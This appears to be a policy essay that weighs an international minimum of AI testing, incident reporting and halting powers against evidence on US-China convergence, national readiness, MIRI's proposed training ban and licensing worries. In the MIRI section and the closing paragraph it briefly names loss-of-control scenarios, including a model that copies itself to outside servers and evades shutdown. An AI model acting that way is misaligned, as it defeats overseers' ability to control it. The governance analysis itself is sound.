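A testing programme that costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of $100 million is worthwhile for a country that would bear 30% of the loss but not for one that would bear 10%, although the world would gain $80 million either way. A government therefore has less reason to pay for prevention when more of the harm would fall on foreigners. This matters less for catastrophes, because if the expected loss is $10 billion, even a 10% share is fifty times the cost of the programme.

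The United States and China can carry out the measures at home because they have the developers. Most countries don't have them, and the Strategic Foresight Group acknowledges that rules for developers depend on the cooperation of a few states. It proposes that importing countries use their leverage, for example by refusing to buy uncertified systems for public services. Brazil could do this without anyone's permission, but it couldn't order a Californian company to test a model during training. Certification also wouldn't stop people in Brazil from downloading the weights of an open model.

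The best evidence that governments needn't share values is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read each one line by line and recorded the risks and kinds of governance it mentioned. The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy.

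The study is good evidence that officials and companies in both countries were writing about similar problems in 2024, but weak evidence of what the two governments would accept now. The team finished its analysis in June 2024, and President Biden's executive order, which supplied many of the American passages, has since been revoked. About twice as many of the documents were Chinese as American, and the team settled differences in classification by discussion without formally measuring how consistent its members were. The clearest areas of overlap also included transparency and reliability, which matter for any software, whereas the common minimum is supposed to deal with catastrophes.

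Sheehan also argues that American officials shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But officials can often learn from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and built anything to deal with it. Each government can then plan around what it has learned instead of assuming that its rival is doing nothing.

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report offers the closest support for the claim that the three measures cover prevention, response and stopping. It sorts dangers by how urgent they are and how widespread and irreversible the damage could be. It recommends rapid reporting and containment for urgent but local dangers. For urgent dangers that could cause widespread and irreversible damage, it recommends testing before deployment and preparations to intervene afterwards. It recommends long-term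 monitoring for harms that build up slowly, such as those to employment and education. The three measures would do little about these slower harms. They also leave out the protection of model weights, and a halt can be useless if the weights have been stolen.

### What rivals can safely share

A government that tests AI at home may still want to compare findings with other governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of doing so with a rival. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

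By these criteria, incident standards are among the easier things to share. Two governments can agree on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain without showing each other a model. Joint evaluation is harder because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use that kind of knowledge to improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A test for hacking ability may also reveal what the testers know about hacking.

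Bucknall and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI equivalent might be a way to cut off an agent's access when it leaves its permitted network. Sheehan's rough test for such exchanges is that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

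Countries can therefore easily adopt testing separately, but testing together is difficult. Bucknall and colleagues would call separate action towards a shared goal "coordination" and joint work "collaboration". The common-minimum argument requires only coordination. This is a large part of its appeal, but it means that national test results may not be comparable.

### Does halting belong on the list?

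The literature on convergence contains little about stopping a model. GCSP's commentary calls for a computation threshold, testing before deployment and incident reporting, but not a power to halt. At the launch in Geneva, Sundeep Waslekar, the president of the Strategic Foresight Group, named the same three as areas for agreement, with a register for dangerous incidents. ICT4Peace's list of shared safeguards adds the protection of weights. Someone choosing a third measure from these texts alone would probably pick the threshold or the protection of weights.

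The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed global compact goes further than the minimum in other ways. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

- an international accord defining unacceptable uses of AI
- common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and test findings
- an insurance scheme, in which insurers would demand strict safety standards
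- a "two-key" system for the most dangerous scientific models, requiring approval from both the developer and an independent body before release

The independent body in the two-key system could block a release, but none of the five parts, as Founding Fuel describes them, would switch off a model already in use.

There is still a good case for including halts, because a test result or an incident report protects nobody unless someone can act on it. Governments have also been separately acquiring the power to order halts. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, Chinese regulators can suspend a service, and in June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models offline with a law written for other purposes. This is the kind of parallel action Sheehan describes, but the governments have not agreed on when to use these powers.

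The difficulty is that a country that halts alone may lose business to its rivals. If K is the value of that business, the selfish calculation becomes

h × L > C + K

K is close to zero for incident reporting and somewhat larger for a few weeks of testing. If a country stops its leading developer for a year, K could exceed every other cost, depending on whether competitors stop too.

A sensible common minimum would therefore include the power to stop a system that is causing serious harm or is about to. Most governments would want that power for their own protection, just as they want the power to recall contaminated food. A long pause in development to avoid some future danger may be justified, but a government considering one has to take into account what its rivals do, so a pause can't be part of a minimum that each country adopts alone.

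### What 24 countries have in place

If governments already agree on these measures, many should have them in place. The World Internet Conference's study was designed to measure how prepared countries are, but it also tested whether they do, more systematically than the convergence literature has. It covered 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), using public information up to 31 August 2026.

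Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The report describes countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the indicators closest to the three measures.

| Indicator | Share of countries with stable arrangements | What a country needed, at a minimum |
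|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and evaluation | Under 40% | Published tests of whole systems or agents, plus either published red-team results or a pre-release check with official guidance |
| Incident reporting | About 25% | An official channel, a legal duty to report and public records of a specific incident since 2024 |
| Emergency response | About 40% | A plan covering AI, an exercise or real response since 2024, and arrangements for coordination, review or recovery |
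| Deployment controls | About 20% | A means of suspending or withdrawing systems, actual use of such measures since 2024, and rules on approval or on reducing risk |

At most about five of the 24 countries, or a fifth, could have stable arrangements for all the measures. By contrast, about two-thirds had them for setting standards and for monitoring risks, and more than half for taking part in international bodies. Governments have found it easier to write standards and take part in international bodies than to receive incident reports or withdraw products.

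These percentages are strong evidence against ICT4Peace's claim that the debate can move on to what governments "are already doing", but they reveal less about what governments would be willing to do as a common minimum. A country with no frontier developer has less reason to build a red team, and the percentages give Ethiopia the same weight as the United States. Strong arrangements in the few countries that build frontier models would matter far more for the safety of those models than a high average.

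The criteria also measure something broader than frontier safety. "Deployment controls" can include action by a privacy regulator against an ordinary chatbot. An order like the one Italy's data protection authority issued against DeepSeek in January 2025 would appear to count, although it concerned personal data and not dangerous capabilities. Red-teaming results can come from a company or university, so a country can score well even if its government has no testers of its own. A country can also reach the second-highest tier for incident reporting without covering near misses.

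Other scoring choices make countries look less prepared than they are. A government that has the power to suspend a model but has never needed to use it can't reach the top two tiers for deployment controls. The researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which penalises secretive governments. America's unpublished testing framework, for instance, would be hard to give credit for. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for EU law, so they are not three independent examples of convergence. The sample also favours countries with plenty of public information, and the report warns against applying the results to countries outside it.

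Two of the three people who led the work are from Chinese institutions, Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third is from the University of Cambridge. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference. Contributors included companies that such rules would affect, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as Western organisations such as SaferAI. The programme's 2025 report had promoted a UN-centred system and criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking, both familiar positions of the Chinese government. These are reasons to check the results but not to dismiss them, because the researchers published their criteria and the kinds of document they used, gave no country an overall score, and reached a conclusion that makes hardly anyone look good.

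### The same words for different fears

American and Chinese officials could truthfully assure each other that they check leading models before release, even if neither country tests for what the other fears. The American scheme concentrates on hacking, while China's compulsory check mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users. A Chinese model could therefore pass at home and still help criminals hack an American hospital, and an American model could do well on a hacking test and still produce political material that Beijing considers a threat to national security.

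Vague categories hide such differences. Mass manipulation is on the Strategic Foresight Group's list of shared dangers, but one government may take it to mean foreign propaganda and another may take it to mean criticism from its own citizens. GCSP's commentary acknowledges that India and many other countries are often more concerned about who gets access to frontier models. Even a seemingly uncontroversial word can cause problems. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents used "transparency" with largely the same meaning, but that China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms used it in a slightly different context.

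Governments can, however, use an existing procedure for a new purpose. According to Sheehan, China's early AI rules were meant to protect its existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content and impose strict rules on companion chatbots, and they are developing safeguards for agents. A country that already registers and tests models can add a hacking test more easily than one that has to build the whole system. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's system without copying the censorship.

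This is a good rebuttal to the claim that China's system is useless for safety, but it doesn't show that the two governments already agree. A country's own tests give it some protection whatever other countries do. To also protect one another, governments must test for at least one harm in common. Hacking is the best candidate, because both countries have networks to defend and can measure whether an attack succeeded.

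### Too weak without limits on development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think governments need to stop the most dangerous AI development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until developers know how to do it safely. They fear that such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this would be unacceptable.

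MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes extra scrutiny starting somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, which is 100 to 1,000 times the size at which MIRI's ban would begin.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how people use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of its top speed, one performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 chips would reach the banned level after

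10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. That is slow enough for most purposes, but better training methods would shorten it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the same 16 chips could produce the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ model in about 67 days.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as computation. It would prohibit work that makes general AI models more capable or verification less reliable, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Penalties for violators would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and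 could extend to disrupting a project.

They want to act before dangerous models exist because enforcement gets harder afterwards. A government that acts early only has to watch the relatively few organisations able to train a frontier model. Once somebody has trained a dangerous one, the government has to watch everyone who might run a copy. Tests of finished models come too late to avoid this. They also think parallel action would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else would overtake them within a couple of years.

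The July break-in supports part of this case, because a rule limited to pre-deployment testing would not have covered OpenAI's research model. But governments could close that gap by requiring precautions during internal use, without banning the training of such models.

MIRI's proposed halt would have severe drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and some governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also accept that a country could break the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. The halt might last for decades. When they wrote, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one.

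Defenders of the common minimum can cite the staged version of MIRI's own plan, in which governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add limits as political support grows. Governments would need skilled testers, reliable incident reports and working contacts long before they could verify a cap on training.

Small steps are enough only if dangerous abilities show up in tests while governments still have time to act. Tests have often given early warning but can miss dangers, and each year of delay puts more chips and model weights beyond governments' reach. Sheehan accepts that parallel action "might well prove insufficient". MIRI's objection is a strong reason not to treat the minimum as adequate protection against loss of control, but it doesn't justify going without testing and incident reports in the meantime.

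### Licensing by another name

Many free-market critics object that a compulsory test and a power to halt amount to licensing, because a cautious company will wait for officials' approval even if no law requires it. The events of June 2026 suggest that this fear is realistic. The Strategic Foresight Group's two-key system would formally require approval for some models, so supporters of the minimum can't claim that none of them want licensing.

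Licensing tends to favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. A safety department that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one with $50 million. Large firms also have the staff to influence the rules. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests.

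A high computation threshold addresses most of the complaint about cost. At the chip speed used above, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $140 million. A company with that budget can afford a $1 million evaluation, which would add less than 1% to the cost of the run.

The threshold doesn't help small companies that publish their weights or build on someone else's open model. A law might require every developer to be able to withdraw its model from use. Only developers that keep their weights private could comply, so the rule, read literally, would ban open-weight frontier models. Lawmakers who don't intend a ban should limit the duty to what a developer controls, such as its own service and download page, and debate the release of weights separately.

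National certification could create another burden. If ten importing countries each required their own $500,000 evaluation, a developer would pay $5 million to sell the same model in all of them. One evaluation that all ten accepted would cost a tenth as much. The World Internet Conference's report recommends starting with shared methods and gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. This would help a small exporter more than a large one, which can pay for all ten evaluations.

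The concern about political control is harder to answer. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would leave officials less room for favouritism, but governments have not agreed to include them in the minimum.

### A floor that becomes a ceiling

Governments have limited time and political capital. Once they have announced that they test models and report incidents, they may treat the problem as solved, and companies can cite the common minimum to argue that stricter rules go beyond what other countries require. More ambitious designs exist. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, for example, proposes a protocol that would ban the development of AI posing an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures. A core group of countries could adopt it first, with an agency to monitor compliance and a joint research laboratory.

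New York offers some evidence of this danger. The state simplified matters for developers by bringing its law close to California's, but it dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its broader requirement to report stolen model weights.

GCSP's commentary defends starting small by claiming that states almost never begin with a comprehensive system for a new technology, and cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Aviation is a poor example because the Paris Convention of 1919 set out broad rules for international flight, including airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, in the same year that daily international passenger services began.

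The ozone treaties fit the argument better. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation but set no limits on harmful chemicals. The Montreal Protocol set limits two years later, and governments then tightened them repeatedly. The 1992 climate convention also began with reporting and general promises, but global emissions kept rising. The ozone negotiators had measurements of the damage that most governments accepted, and industry could develop affordable substitutes for the chemicals. AI policy does not yet have an agreed measure of danger or a substitute for more capable models that developers would accept.

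Legislators can make the better outcome more likely by stating that countries and states may go beyond the minimum, setting a date to review whether the measures work, and deciding in advance what would justify stronger action. For example, governments could agree to meet within 30 days to discuss limits on training if two AI safety institutes independently found that a model could copy itself to outside servers and evade attempts to shut it down.
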